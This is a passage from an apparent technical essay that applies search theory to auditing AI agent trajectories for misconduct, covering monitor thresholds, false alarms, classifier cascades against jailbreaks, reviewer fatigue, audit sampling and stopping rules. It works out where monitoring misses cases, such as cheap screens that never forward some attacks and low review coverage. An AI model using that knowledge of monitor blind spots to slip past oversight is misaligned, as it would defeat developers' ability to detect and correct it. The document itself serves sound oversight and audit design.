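The audit scheduler in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* ranks its checks the same way, by how much each lowers the log probability of a miss per unit of cost. This quantity is equivalent to the detection rate a in the law of random search. If looks can be divided, a developer with many cells can pick the best technology for each cell and then divide the hours by Koopman's rule.

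Suppose a person needs ten minutes to read a trajectory and recognises 90 per cent of bad ones. The value of this person's review is 0.23 per minute. If a reviewer's time costs a dollar a minute, a ten-cent reading by a trusted model costs as much as six seconds of that time. Even if the model catches only half of the bad trajectories, the value of its review is 6.9 per minute, 30 times the person's. On these figures, the developer should have the model read the trajectory repeatedly and never use a human reviewer.

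That advice is wrong if the model keeps missing the same things. Kadane's rule also covers technologies that become less effective with use, as long as their value never rises from one use to the next. The searcher then compares the next use of each. Suppose the model can recognise only 60 per cent of bad trajectories at all, and each reading catches five-sixths of those. Its first reading still catches half of all cases, but the later ones add little:

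| Next look | Chance of catching a case missed so far | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Model, first reading | 50% | 6.9 |
| Model, second reading | 17% | 1.8 |
| Model, third reading | 3.3% | 0.34 |
| Person, first reading | 90% | 0.23 |
| Model, fourth reading | 0.6% | 0.06 |

The best plan is now three readings by the model and then one by a person. The model's readings catch just under 60 per cent of cases for 30 cents, and the person raises the total to 96 per cent for another ten dollars. This assumes that the person's misses are independent of the model's. When a model is this cheap, people are worth paying because they notice things the model never would. People who tended to miss the same things as the model would add much less.

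### Finding the target soon

A developer tracing a known incident may want to minimize the average search time rather than maximize the chance of finding it by a deadline, and this can change which check is better. Suppose a model reading costs as much as four minutes of a person's time and catches half of bad trajectories, with each reading's misses independent of the others. If the misconduct is known to be in one trajectory, repeated model readings find it after the equivalent of eight minutes on average, and repeated human readings after eleven. With a budget of 20 minutes, however, five model readings succeed with probability 0.97 and two human readings with probability 0.99.

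Clarkson, Glazebrook and Lin (2018), in *Fast or Slow*, study how to minimise the average search time when there are many cells and each allows a fast look or a slow, more thorough one. Write q_f and t_f for the detection probability and time of the fast look, and q_s and t_s for those of the slow one. They prove two rules:

- If q_s/t_s is at least q_f/t_f, some best plan uses only slow looks in that cell.
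- If q_f(1 − q_s)/t_f is at least q_s/t_s, some best plan uses only fast looks there.

The slow look is the better choice in a tie because repeated fast looks overlap. In their proof, Clarkson and colleagues picture a fast look as sweeping a random part of the cell, and a slow look as sweeping all of it once. When the condition for using only fast looks holds, a fast look is worth more per minute than the slow look, even if the slow look has already failed. A searcher who took the slow look would therefore follow it immediately with a fast one, and would have done better to reverse the order. The same argument applies again after each fast look, so the searcher should keep postponing the slow look forever.

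These rules give two limits for the person who takes ten minutes and catches 90 per cent, working with a model that catches half. Only the model should read if a model reading costs less than 33 seconds of the person's time, and only the person should read if it costs more than about five and a half minutes. Between these limits, the best choice depends on the other cells and on what earlier looks have found.

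Clarkson gives an example of such a case, restated here as an audit. Deployment A contains the misconduct with probability 0.6. A model check of A takes one hour and catches it 40 per cent of the time, while a human check takes 1.64 hours and catches it 64 per cent of the time. Otherwise the misconduct is in deployment B, where a check takes 2.5 hours and always catches it. In A, the model has a slightly higher detection rate per hour than the human, 0.40 against 0.39. Yet checking A once with the model, then B, then A repeatedly with the model until the misconduct is found takes 3.80 hours on average. Replacing only the first model check with a human one reduces this to 3.72 hours, because the developer is then less likely to spend 2.5 hours on B while the misconduct is in A.

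Kadane concluded in a 2015 paper that the searcher should always take the look with the highest chance of success per unit of cost, even with several technologies. In a later correction, he acknowledged a counterexample from Clarkson. The counterexample concerns only the expected cost of finding the target, not the rule for a fixed budget. Kadane also added a missing condition to another theorem, that every look has some chance of overlooking the target, and reversed the inequalities in a misstated lemma.

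The loss from using a single kind of check can be small. A bound by Clarkson and colleagues guarantees that using only human checks in A takes at most 2.5 per cent longer than the best plan. The actual average is 3.73 hours.

### Why the classical theory leaves out false alarms

The classical model assumes that a look at an empty cell never produces a detection. *Multi-Agent Discrete Search with Limited Visibility* (2017) explains that without this assumption, the searcher must plan under partial information and often has to rely on approximations or on special structure in the problem. A detection no longer ends the search, so the searcher must decide whether to investigate it, look again or move on. The best choice can depend on every result so far.

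*Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets* simplifies the problem by making the searcher decide immediately whether each contact is the target. The search ends at the first contact the searcher accepts. A developer would be in this position if it shut down the first agent that set off an alarm and then stopped looking.

*Optimal discrete search with imperfect specificity* (Kress, Lin and Szechtman, 2008) instead models a search in which a team investigates every detection. Its example is a hostage hidden in a city. A sensor searches one block at a time, and when it reports a detection, a ground team goes to the address. If the hostage is elsewhere in the block, the team will still find him. If he is not in the block, the team clears it and the sensor never needs to search it again.

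Let p be the prior for a cell, r the probability that the sensor detects a target there, and f the probability that it raises a false alarm when the target is elsewhere. A sensor look takes time c, and clearing the cell after a false alarm takes time C. Kress and colleagues prove that, to find the right cell soonest on average, the searcher should next search the cell with the largest value of

pr/(c + fC).

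This is the classical search index when there are no false alarms (f = 0). False alarms add an expected cost of fC to each look in wasted investigation.

Suppose the misconduct is in deployment A with probability 0.6 and in deployment B with probability 0.4. An automated scan takes one hour and never misses it, but falsely flags A half the time when A is harmless and B one time in 20 when B is harmless. Investigating a false alarm takes ten hours, so scanning a harmless deployment takes an average of 6 hours for A and 1.5 for B. The index is therefore 0.6/6 = 0.10 for A and 0.4/1.5 = 0.27 for B. Flagging the right deployment takes 3.4 hours on average if the developer scans A first and 1.9 if the developer scans B first. The developer should start with B, although it is less likely to contain the misconduct, because its scan raises fewer false alarms.

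How much this matters depends on how long an investigation takes. If investigations are extremely long or risky, the searcher may care most that the first alarm is genuine, and should then rank cells by pr/f, the prior multiplied by the likelihood ratio of an alarm. If there are enough investigators to check every alarm while the sensor keeps working, false alarms don't affect the order. The searcher should then rank cells by pr, provided all looks take the same time.

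The searcher does not have to recalculate the search order after each false alarm. Kress and colleagues show that the searcher can set the order in advance, assuming every look finds nothing, and then follow it while skipping any cell that investigators have cleared.

Their model suits AI audits best when each cell is a single trajectory, since a reviewer can clear a trajectory but rarely a whole deployment. Even then, it is doubtful that investigators are infallible or that repeated looks by the sensor are independent, as the model assumes. If a monitor always gives the same trajectory the same score, running it a second time adds no information.

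The formula still shows how quickly false alarms dominate the cost. If scanning a trajectory costs as much as one second of a reviewer's time and investigating a flag takes ten minutes, a false-flag rate of 0.5 per cent adds an average of three seconds of reviewer time per harmless trajectory, which is three times the cost of the scan.

### A million trajectories and 600 readings

The searcher in Kress and colleagues' model continues until they find the target, but a developer usually has a fixed number of review hours. Suppose a developer has a million trajectories, ten of them bad, and 100 hours of human review. Reviewers take ten minutes per trajectory, so they can read 600, and they recognise 90 per cent of the bad ones they read.

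Without a monitor, they would choose 600 trajectories at random and find about 0.005 bad ones on average. Now give them a monitor that catches 80 per cent of bad trajectories and falsely flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. It flags eight bad trajectories and about 5,000 harmless ones. The reviewers can read only 600 of these flags. If they choose them at random, they find

8 × (600 ÷ 5,008) × 0.9,

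or 0.86 bad trajectories on average.

If a stricter monitor catches only half of the bad trajectories but falsely flags just 0.05 per cent of harmless ones, it flags five bad trajectories and about 500 harmless ones. The reviewers can read all 505 flags in 84 hours, and they find 4.5 bad trajectories on average. That is five times as many as they find with the looser monitor, even though the stricter one misses more.

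To see why, let m be the number of bad trajectories and N the number of harmless ones. Let r and f be the monitor's catch rate and false-flag rate, h the chance that a reviewer recognises a bad trajectory, and K the number of trajectories that reviewers can read. The monitor raises

F = mr + Nf

flags. If F is no more than K, reviewers find hmr bad trajectories on average. If F is larger and they choose flags at random, they find hmrK/F, which equals

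hK ÷ (1 + (N/m)(f/r)).

When a monitor raises more flags than reviewers can read, its catch rate matters only relative to its false-flag rate. A monitor that caught all ten bad trajectories but falsely flagged 0.5 per cent of the rest would lead reviewers to only 1.08 of the ten on average.

A developer can use these formulas to set the threshold score above which the monitor flags a trajectory. Lowering the threshold catches more misconduct while reviewers have time to spare. Once their time is full, lowering it further usually hurts, because the extra flags displace ones that are more likely to be real misconduct. The best threshold is therefore normally the one at which the flags just fill the available review time. The developer has to set it together with the number of reviewers, and change it when that number changes.

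With more hours, the looser monitor eventually becomes the better one. The table shows the average number of bad trajectories that reviewers find:

| Hours of review | Stricter monitor | Looser monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 522 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 835 | 4.5 | 7.2 |

The extra finds take much more review time. If the two columns describe one monitor with two thresholds, reviewers find a bad trajectory every 19 hours during the first 84 hours. Reading all the additional flags takes them another 751 hours and yields only 2.7 more, or one every 278 hours.

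All these figures assume that reviewers read flagged trajectories in random order, roughly as they would if they took them in order of arrival. If the monitor also gives scores, reviewers can start with the highest. With the lower threshold, they would read the 505 most suspicious trajectories first and spend the remaining 95 readings on the next band, finding an average of 4.6 cases of misconduct. A threshold that is too low does little harm when reviewers work in order of score and a higher score always means a higher probability of misconduct.

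### Putting a stronger model in between

The developer could also have a stronger trusted model read the looser monitor's 5,008 flags before people do. At ten cents each, this would cost about $500, as much as eight hours of human review. If the stronger model flagged 90 per cent of the bad trajectories and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, it would pass on about 257 trajectories, which people could read in 43 hours. They would find 6.5 bad trajectories on average, two more than with the stricter monitor alone, and at a lower cost.

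However, a 5 per cent false-flag rate measured on ordinary traffic would probably be too optimistic. The harmless trajectories that reach the stronger model are those the monitor already flagged as suspicious, such as legitimate security work, and the stronger model may wrongly flag them too. If it flags 20 per cent of them, people receive about 1,007 trajectories, can read only 600, and find 3.9 bad ones, which is fewer than they would find with the stricter monitor and no middle stage. To keep the number of flagged trajectories within the 600 that people can read, the stronger model's false-flag rate on the cases the monitor sends it has to stay below about 12 per cent.

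### What two-stage screening costs in practice

Developers already use similar cascades to block misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that protects Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10 per cent to a stronger one that costs roughly three times as much to run. Because the small classifier escalates exchanges rather than refusing them, the system can tolerate many false alarms from it. The designers set its threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test sets.

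This choice makes sense because another model reviews the flagged exchanges. People would need almost 17,000 hours to read 10 per cent of a million exchanges at ten minutes each. The stronger classifier's designers calibrated it to flag 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, when it runs on its own. On similar traffic it would flag at most 1,000 of a million exchanges, which people could read in 167 hours.

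The small classifier accounts for about 77 per cent of the cascade's total cost, because it screens everything. If screening costs a third as much as the stronger check and a tenth of the traffic goes on to that check, the cascade costs 43 per cent as much as using the stronger check on all traffic. Even a perfect screen that passed nothing on would reduce this only to 33 per cent, so the developer needs a cheaper screen to save much more.

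Probes, which read the activity that a model produces anyway, can serve as a first screen. According to *Exstill* (2026), a probe on Claude's activity now screens all traffic and passes what it flags to a stronger combination of a probe and a classifier. In a system for Google's Gemini, a probe sends about 8 per cent of traffic to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the pair performs better than Flash alone. *Exstill* puts the pair's cost at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's, which is surprisingly low, because reading 8 per cent of the traffic would normally cost about 8 per cent as much as reading all of it. The inputs sent to Flash might be shorter than average. The Gemini team had the most difficulty moving from short inputs to long ones, which may also be a problem for anyone who wants to screen long agent trajectories.

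*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its cascade with two thresholds on the probe score. The language model reads only the inputs that score between them, so the share of inputs in that band determines the extra compute. The cascade relies on the probe alone for inputs outside the band. When misconduct is very rare, even the highest scores may be mostly false alarms, so an auditor would still need to check everything above the upper threshold.

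*CT0* (2026) tests a similar design on 2,210 requests from WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts. A small classifier screens each request in eight milliseconds and sends those with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 to a generative model for a verdict. The cascade detected 94.4 per cent of harmful requests while using the generative model on about a third of inputs. The generative model alone detected 96.7 per cent on a smaller sample, with the same false-flag rate, so the cascade's advantage is that it uses that model less often.

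The cascade wrongly flagged 14.8 per cent of harmless requests, yet 98.4 per cent of its flags were correct, which implies that about nine-tenths of the test requests were harmful. In real traffic, where harmful requests are rare, the same error rate would mean that most of the flags sent to reviewers were false alarms.

A cheap first check also limits what the whole system can catch. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measures this for attacks on websites, where labelled examples are easier to obtain than for AI misconduct. Running one of its models, Jev, on ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year. A cheap screen that sends Jev only the most suspicious 20 per cent would cut that cost by about four-fifths. The study set the thresholds so that the system escalated about 5 per cent of harmless requests, with or without the screen.

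Jev alone escalated 99 per cent of path-traversal attacks, which try to reach files outside the folder a website is meant to share. The rate fell to 19 per cent when a screen based on short character or word sequences came first, to 79 per cent with a small language model as the screen, and to 97 per cent with a set of rules not learned from past attacks. None of the screens had been trained on this kind of attack.

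The rules were less successful on recent real exploits, where the system escalated 73 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for Jev alone. It escalated only 29 per cent of the attacks that bypass a login, because the rules gave 80 per cent of them a score of zero, the same score they gave most harmless traffic. Jev could not catch attacks that the screen never forwarded. An auditor could estimate how many attacks are missed this way by having the stronger model read a random sample of what the screen rejects.

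### Reading a queue of false alarms

In the million-trajectory example, people recognise 90 per cent of the bad trajectories they review, whichever monitor flagged them. About one flag in 101 is real with the stricter monitor, compared with one in 626 with the looser one. A reviewer who reads six flags an hour from the looser monitor would see a real case about once every 104 hours.

There is little direct evidence on how people read AI transcripts under such conditions. In Lijo's experiment, AI reviewers usually stopped looking anything up when they believed that errors were rare. In code review records, people approve more of AI agents' work as they gain experience. Neither result shows how often a person overlooks a real case after hundreds of false alarms, so any figure for that rate is an assumption.

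The loss would not have to be extreme to change the developer's choice. With 835 hours, reviewers could read everything the looser monitor flags and find 7.2 bad trajectories, compared with 4.5 using the stricter one. If so many false alarms lowered their recognition rate from 90 to 56 per cent, they would find only 4.5 with the looser monitor too, after reading ten times as many trajectories. Fatigue is therefore another reason for a stricter threshold, even when there are enough reviewers to read every flag.

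Reviewers may also anchor on the monitor's verdict, starting from it and adjusting too little. A persuasive explanation for a flag could draw attention to one suspicious command and away from a worse one, while a low score could encourage a reviewer to skim. A developer could measure this effect by planting known bad trajectories in the queue and hiding the monitor's score and explanation for a random half of them. If reviewers recognise more of the planted cases when the score and explanation are hidden, they should read each trajectory before seeing either.

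Planted cases would also make bad trajectories seem less rare to reviewers. The stricter monitor leaves 95 of the 600 readings unused. If the developer used 60 of them for planted cases, reviewers would see a bad trajectory about once in every nine readings instead of once in 101. Reviewing the planted cases would take ten hours, and comparing recognition rates with many and few planted cases would show whether the reviewers became more alert.

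## What the audit is for: finding one case, finding all, or measuring a rate

Koopman's rule maximises the chance of finding a single target. That is the right aim when one proven case would be enough to stop a deployment. A developer may instead want to find every case so that it can repair the damage, or to learn which deployment has the problem, or to measure how often misconduct occurs. Each aim can require a different division of the same budget.

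### One case or as many as possible

Suppose two deployments have 1,000 trajectories each. There is a 50 per cent chance that a faulty update reached deployment A and produced 20 bad trajectories; otherwise A contains none. Deployment B certainly contains three bad trajectories. Auditors can read 400 trajectories and recognise every bad one they read.

| Audits in A and B | Chance of finding at least one case | Average number of cases found |
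|---|---|---|
| 400 and 0 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 65 and 335 | 81% | 1.7 |
| 0 and 400 | 78% | 1.2 |

An audit in A finds more cases on average, because A contains ten on average and B only three. But a developer that needs just one case should spend most of its audits on B, because B certainly contains at least one.

Auditors who can change the plan as they go will do better. If they read 100 trajectories in A and find nothing, the chance that the update reached A falls from 50 to 11 per cent, and they should move to B. If they find one bad trajectory, they know that A contains 19 more.

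The best order of looks is simpler when cases occur independently of one another. Smith and Kimeldorf (1975), in *Discrete Sequential Search for One of Many Objects*, studied the cheapest way to find at least one of an unknown number of objects. They proved that the best strategy has a simple form if that number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events. Let m be the average number of cases that a look would find, and c its cost. The searcher should take looks in decreasing order of

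(1 − e^(−m))/c,

which is the chance of finding at least one case per unit of cost. For a searcher who has to find all the objects, *Binomial Searching for a Random Number of Multinomially Hidden Objects* derives a different index:

(e^m − 1)/c.

Suppose a four-hour review of one deployment would find two cases on average, and a one-hour review of another would find half a case. Both average 0.5 cases per hour. A developer that needs only one case should start with the short review, which has the higher index (0.39 against 0.22), because a second case from the long review would add nothing. A developer that has to find every case should start with the long review, which has the higher index for that goal (1.6 against 0.65), because the search ends only when no cases remain, and this is more likely after a review that removes two on average.

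AI misconduct may often violate the assumption that cases are independent, since one flaw in training can produce many similar cases. Assaf and Zamir (1985), in *Optimal Sequential Search*, showed that when there are several objects and the searcher is unsure how they are distributed, the best strategy may be very different from the classical one. In *Continuous and discrete search for one of many objects*, they proved that a searcher who can divide effort freely should always search the box with the highest chance of a find per unit of cost, however many objects there are. If effort comes only in whole looks, this rule can fail even with two boxes.

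A developer may have no usable prior. For this case, *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (Lidbetter and Lin, 2018) analyzes the strategy with the lowest average cost in the worst case. Opening a box either finds one object or proves that the box is now empty. Suppose there are two boxes with equal costs and two objects. A searcher who picks at random each time, among the boxes that may still contain something, needs 2.75 looks on average if both objects are in the same box. The best strategy is to look in the same box again with probability two-thirds after finding the first object, and it needs 2.67 looks on average wherever the objects are.

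With n boxes and k objects, the best strategy needs k(n + k)/(k + 1) looks on average. Finding five cases in ten deployments would take 12.5 looks, compared with five if the developer already knew where they were. Lidbetter and Lin call this kind of difference regret, and it may be a fairer measure of an audit team than total cost, because some of the cost is unavoidable. If all five cases are in a deployment where each look costs $10, any team would have to spend at least $50 to find them.

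In their model, searching a place always finds any object there. Lidbetter notes that little is known about games with several targets, and lists imperfect detection and finding only some of the targets among the open questions.

### Weighting cases by harm

Because some cases matter more than others, a developer with a fixed budget can multiply each prior by the harm that finding the case would prevent, then apply Koopman's rule to the products.

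The three deployments have priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a detection rate of 1 per hour and two hours of review between them. Suppose misconduct would do 10 units of harm in the third deployment and 1 unit in either of the others. The plan that prevents the most expected harm spends 1.24 hours on the third deployment, 0.73 on the first and only two minutes on the second. Compared with the plan most likely to find the misconduct, it lowers the chance of finding it from 0.588 to 0.39 but raises the expected harm prevented from 0.59 to 1.03 units.

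Harm has a different effect when the searcher has no fixed budget. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* considers a searcher who pays for each look, earns a reward that depends on where the object was, and may stop at any time. It proves that an optimal searcher either looks next in the box with the highest classical index, which ignores the rewards, or never looks in that box. The rewards determine which boxes are worth searching but not their order, because the order of two boxes that will both be searched affects only how soon the search ends. Harm should also affect the order if the misconduct continues during the audit, because finding the most harmful case sooner then prevents more harm.

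Severity can also affect detection. *Sequential Search for an Unknown Number of Objects of Nonuniform Size* assumes that the probability of discovering an object is proportional to its size. Under that assumption and the law of random search, an effort that gives a 90 per cent chance of finding a large case gives a 21 per cent chance of finding one a tenth of its size. The cases auditors find first would then be larger than most of those that remain. AI misconduct may not follow this pattern, since a single altered permission can do more harm than a long and obvious failure.

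### Naming the deployment without finding the case

Sometimes a developer needs to know only which deployment to suspend. It can identify the deployment by finding the misconduct, or guess if the search fails. Search theorists call this a whereabouts search.

Tognetti's *An Optimal Strategy for a Whereabouts Search* shows that a searcher with n equally likely areas and n looks should leave one area unsearched. Kadane's *Optimal Whereabouts Search* proves more generally that the searcher should never search the area they will guess if the search fails.

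A two-cell example that Pierce (1978), in *A New Look at the Relation Between Information Theory and Search Theory*, takes from an earlier paper by Mela helps to explain this. The target is equally likely to be in either cell, and a look in the right cell finds it half the time. The searcher has two looks:

| Looks in each cell | Chance of finding the target | Chance of naming the right cell |
|---|---|---|
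| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

If the searcher looks once in each cell, they find the target half the time and otherwise have to guess between two equally likely cells. If they look twice in the first cell and don't find the target, they guess the second. That guess is wrong only if the target is in the first cell and both looks missed it, which has probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Looking in the second cell wouldn't help, because the searcher would name that cell whether or not the look succeeded.

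In the example with three deployments, the difference is larger. Koopman's two-hour plan finds the misconduct with probability 0.588, and guessing after a failed search raises the chance of naming the right deployment to 0.74. The best whereabouts plan spends no time in the first deployment, 1.55 hours in the second and 0.45 in the third, and the auditor names the first if the search finds nothing. This plan identifies the right deployment with probability 0.87 but finds the misconduct with probability only 0.27, so it is unsuitable for a developer that has to show evidence to a regulator. It also requires the misconduct to be in one of the three deployments.

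Pierce compared both aims with a third, gaining as much information as possible about the target's location. In Mela's example, putting both looks in one cell gains more information. However, Pierce found that the plan with the best chance of detection gains the most information over a broad intermediate range of effort, while the whereabouts plan gains the most for very large efforts.

### Measuring how often misconduct occurs

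To estimate a rate, auditors need to read trajectories where misconduct is unlikely as well as those where it is likely. Suppose a developer has 100,000 trajectories, and auditors can read 1,000 of them and judge each one correctly. The 1,000 with the highest suspicion scores include 50 bad ones, and the other 99,000 include 99, so the true rate is 0.149 per cent.

If auditors read the whole top band, they find 50 cases of misconduct, in 5 per cent of their audits. That percentage is 34 times the true rate. If they treat all the unread trajectories as harmless, their estimate is 0.05 per cent, a third of the true rate. They could not learn which figure was closer by doing more audits of the same kind.

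The auditors can correct for selection if every trajectory had some chance of an audit and they recorded that chance. Each bad trajectory they find then counts as 1 divided by its probability of selection. Suppose they read 500 trajectories at random from each band. A bad trajectory from the top band had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so it counts as 2, and one from the rest counts as 198. On average they find 25 in the top band and half a case in the rest, so the estimate averages 50 + 99 = 149, the true number of bad trajectories.

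The estimate is right on average but imprecise in any single audit. About 60 per cent of such audits would find nothing outside the top band and put the rate near 0.05 per cent. Finding one case outside that band would raise the estimate to about 0.25 per cent.

The division that minimises this error is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Let Nₕ be the number of trajectories in band h and Sₕ the standard deviation of the audit results there, which is √(r(1 − r)) if a share r of the trajectories is bad. With L audits in total, band h should receive

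L × NₕSₕ ÷ (N₁S₁ + N₂S₂ + …).

In the example this gives 65 audits to the top band and 935 to the rest:

| Audits in the top band and the rest | Cases found | Share of audits that find misconduct | Typical error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 0 | 50 | 5% | No correction possible |
| 500 and 500 | 25.5 | 2.6% | 0.14 points |
| 65 and 935 (Neyman) | 4.2 | 0.42% | 0.11 points |
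| 10 and 990 (in proportion to size) | 1.5 | 0.15% | 0.12 points |

An even split finds 17 times as many cases as proportional sampling, and its typical error is only about a sixth larger. It therefore suits a developer that wants both to find cases and to estimate the rate. But all these errors are close to the size of the rate, so 1,000 audits measure such rare misconduct poorly however the developer divides them.

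Tax authorities have the same two aims. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used records of random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service from 2006 to 2014 to simulate choosing 600 tax returns a year from more than 10,000. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, but the model's estimate of the average underpayment was off by 16.4 per cent on average. Random selection recovered only $12.7 million. The paper's method groups returns by predicted risk, samples the riskier groups more heavily and uses the recorded selection probabilities to correct the estimate. It recovered $41.5 million with a bias of 0.4 per cent. Its estimates varied about twice as much between runs as those from random selection, so here too an audit plan that finds more gives a less precise estimate of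 the rate.

### Using model judgments to save human audits

A model can judge every trajectory, while people can audit only a few. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the simplest way to combine the two, which is to have people audit a random sample, measure how much the model overstates the rate of bad trajectories there, and subtract that from the model's overall rate. Suppose the model flags 3 per cent of all trajectories and 3.2 per cent of the sample, but people find that only 1.2 per cent of the sample is bad. The model overstates the rate by 2 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 1 per cent.

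If people audit some trajectories more often than others, they have to divide each correction by π, the probability of auditing that trajectory. Let F be the model's score and Y the human verdict. An audited trajectory contributes F + (Y − F)/π to the average, and an unaudited one contributes F.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to choose the best of several AI systems. It proves that simply averaging selectively audited results can give the wrong answer even after infinitely many audits. In the paper's customer-support study, three combinations of a model and a prompt assigned priorities to support tickets. An OpenAI model judged every answer, and the method selected about 10 per cent for auditing against verified outcomes. The method chose the best combination in all 40 trials.

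The study was an easy test, however. All three combinations had an accuracy of roughly 0.85, but a penalty for long answers left them with scores of 0.85, 0.68 and 0.28. A computer can measure answer length without any human audit. In a harder test with six systems, the best two led the next by only about 0.015. The method chose one of those two in 80 per cent of trials at an audit rate of about 11 per cent, and in 85 per cent at a rate of 50 per cent.

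In a November revision, Ao and colleagues compared four systems that classified 385 banking queries, aiming to choose one whose accuracy was within a percentage point of the best. All four gave the same answer to 338 queries, so checking those could not change the comparison. Sampling only the other 47 reduced the average number of human labels from 222 to 28, and a method that adapted to the results reduced it to 24. A developer choosing between two monitors could similarly audit only the trajectories on which they disagree. This would show which monitor is better, but not how often misconduct occurs, because both could miss the same cases.

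Developers can also use the model's confidence to decide which outputs people should check, but this is risky. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this approach on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. People had already judged whether the evidence supported each of a system's 1,000 answers. The researchers made an estimate for each system using only 250 of these labels, then compared it with the result from all 1,000.

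Liu and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bands by automatic score. Sampling each band in proportion to its size often halved the squared error of a plain random sample. They then used the automatic scores to approximate Neyman allocation. Compared with proportional sampling, the effect ranged from a 49.5 per cent reduction in squared error to a 71.7 per cent increase. In the worst case, the scores in the top band were almost all close to 1, so the rule cut that band's quota from 25 labels to five, even though people had rejected 23 per cent of its answers. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within bands. The worst case is another reason to spend some audits on trajectories that a monitor rates as harmless.

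*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives how often to buy an expensive rating when a cheap one is available. The probability of buying one for an item should be proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on that item, capped at 1. In one test, this method needed about 40 per cent of the usual budget for the same precision, though the expensive rater was a larger model rather than a person.

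They also show that, if audits are random, the cheap ratings help only when their mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the expensive ones, by a margin that depends on the cost of each. Raw flags fail this test when misconduct is rare. If one trajectory in 100,000 is bad, the variance is about 0.00001, while a false-flag rate of 0.1 per cent produces a mean squared error of about 0.001, 100 times the variance. The developer should then calibrate the flags or use them only to form bands.

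With very few labels, a developer may prefer a slightly biased estimate that varies less. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) obtains one by constraining the judge's error rates to plausible values. The developer still needs to continue human audits. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that estimates no longer become more precise at the usual rate if the judge is imperfect and the chance of human review shrinks towards zero.

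### What an empty search proves

Let p be the probability, before an audit, that misconduct occurred, and d the chance that the audit would have found it. If the audit finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd).

The numerator is the chance that misconduct occurred and the audit missed it, and the denominator is the chance that the audit finds nothing for any reason. The developer with two million trajectories and 400 audits has a value of d of 0.00016 if it samples at random, and of 0.12 if it reads the highest scores and the monitor is as good as assumed earlier. The table shows how little either search would prove:

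| Chance that the audit would have found it | Before: 10% | Before: 50% | Before: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.12 | 8.9% | 47% | 89% |
| 0.80 | 2.2% | 17% | 64% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |

A developer that reports a search that found nothing should therefore also report d and how it estimated d. Even a thorough search that finds nothing leaves considerable doubt if there was strong evidence of misconduct beforehand.

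If auditors read n randomly chosen trajectories and find no misconduct, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, assuming they never miss a bad trajectory. If they recognise only a share q of bad trajectories, the limit rises to 3/(qn), which is 0.94 per cent for 400 audits and q = 0.8. The limit applies only to the group of trajectories they sampled from, so auditors who read 400 from the top band learn almost nothing about the rate elsewhere.

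### When to stop

A search for one case can end when reviewers confirm the first one. If none appears, the developer can stop when the probability of misconduct falls below a level it chose in advance. Suppose that probability starts at 10 per cent and each pass independently catches half of the cases. Four clean passes bring it below 1 per cent. But if reviewers can never recognise 30 per cent of cases, more passes can't bring it below 3.2 per cent, and the developer needs a different method of review.

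It can be a mistake to stop as soon as the next check costs more than its expected gain. Suppose misconduct is certainly in one of two equally likely deployments, finding it is worth $100,000, and a check that never misses costs $60,000. The first check has an expected gain of $50,000, so on its own it loses $10,000 on average. But if it finds nothing, the second check is certain to succeed and gains $40,000 after its cost. Since that happens half the time, the two-check plan gains $10,000 on average. When all finds are equally valuable, *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* shows that the searcher should either make the check with the highest index or stop, but the decision to stop has to take later checks into account.

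A developer that wants to find every case can estimate how many remain. If its auditors catch 80 per cent of planted cases and have found 40 real ones, there are probably about ten left, or more if real cases are harder to recognise than planted ones. Another pass is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent exceeds its cost.

When the aim is to measure a rate, checking the results repeatedly during the audit makes ordinary confidence limits unreliable. Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 1 per cent of trajectories are bad. It stops if it has found no bad trajectories after 300 audits, only one after 474, or only two after 630. Each result on its own gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 1 per cent. But if the true rate is exactly 1 per cent, a developer that can stop at any of these three points will pass about 9 per cent of the time, rather than 5 per cent.

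The developer can fix the number of audits in advance or use a confidence sequence, a set of limits that stays valid however often anyone checks it. Ao and colleagues use confidence sequences to decide when to stop. These limits are wider than those for a fixed number of audits, so an audit can take much longer. In one of their tests with four systems, the limits stayed valid in all 1,000 runs, but none had reached a decision after 2,000 rounds.

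## Coverage: where laboratories have put their review effort

Coverage, the share of activity in a cell that receives any review, is the first limit on an audit's chance of finding misconduct.

If a monitor reads a random share c of a cell's trajectories and recognises a bad one with probability q, it finds a single bad trajectory with probability cq. However good the monitor is, this cannot exceed c. With m bad trajectories, the earlier formula for random audits gives the chance of finding at least one as

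1 − (1 − cq)ᵐ.

Suppose a monitor reads 0.2 per cent of trajectories and recognises every bad one it reads. If four trajectories are bad, it finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.998⁴, or 0.8 per cent. An even chance of finding one would require about 350 bad trajectories, and a 95 per cent chance would require about 1,500.

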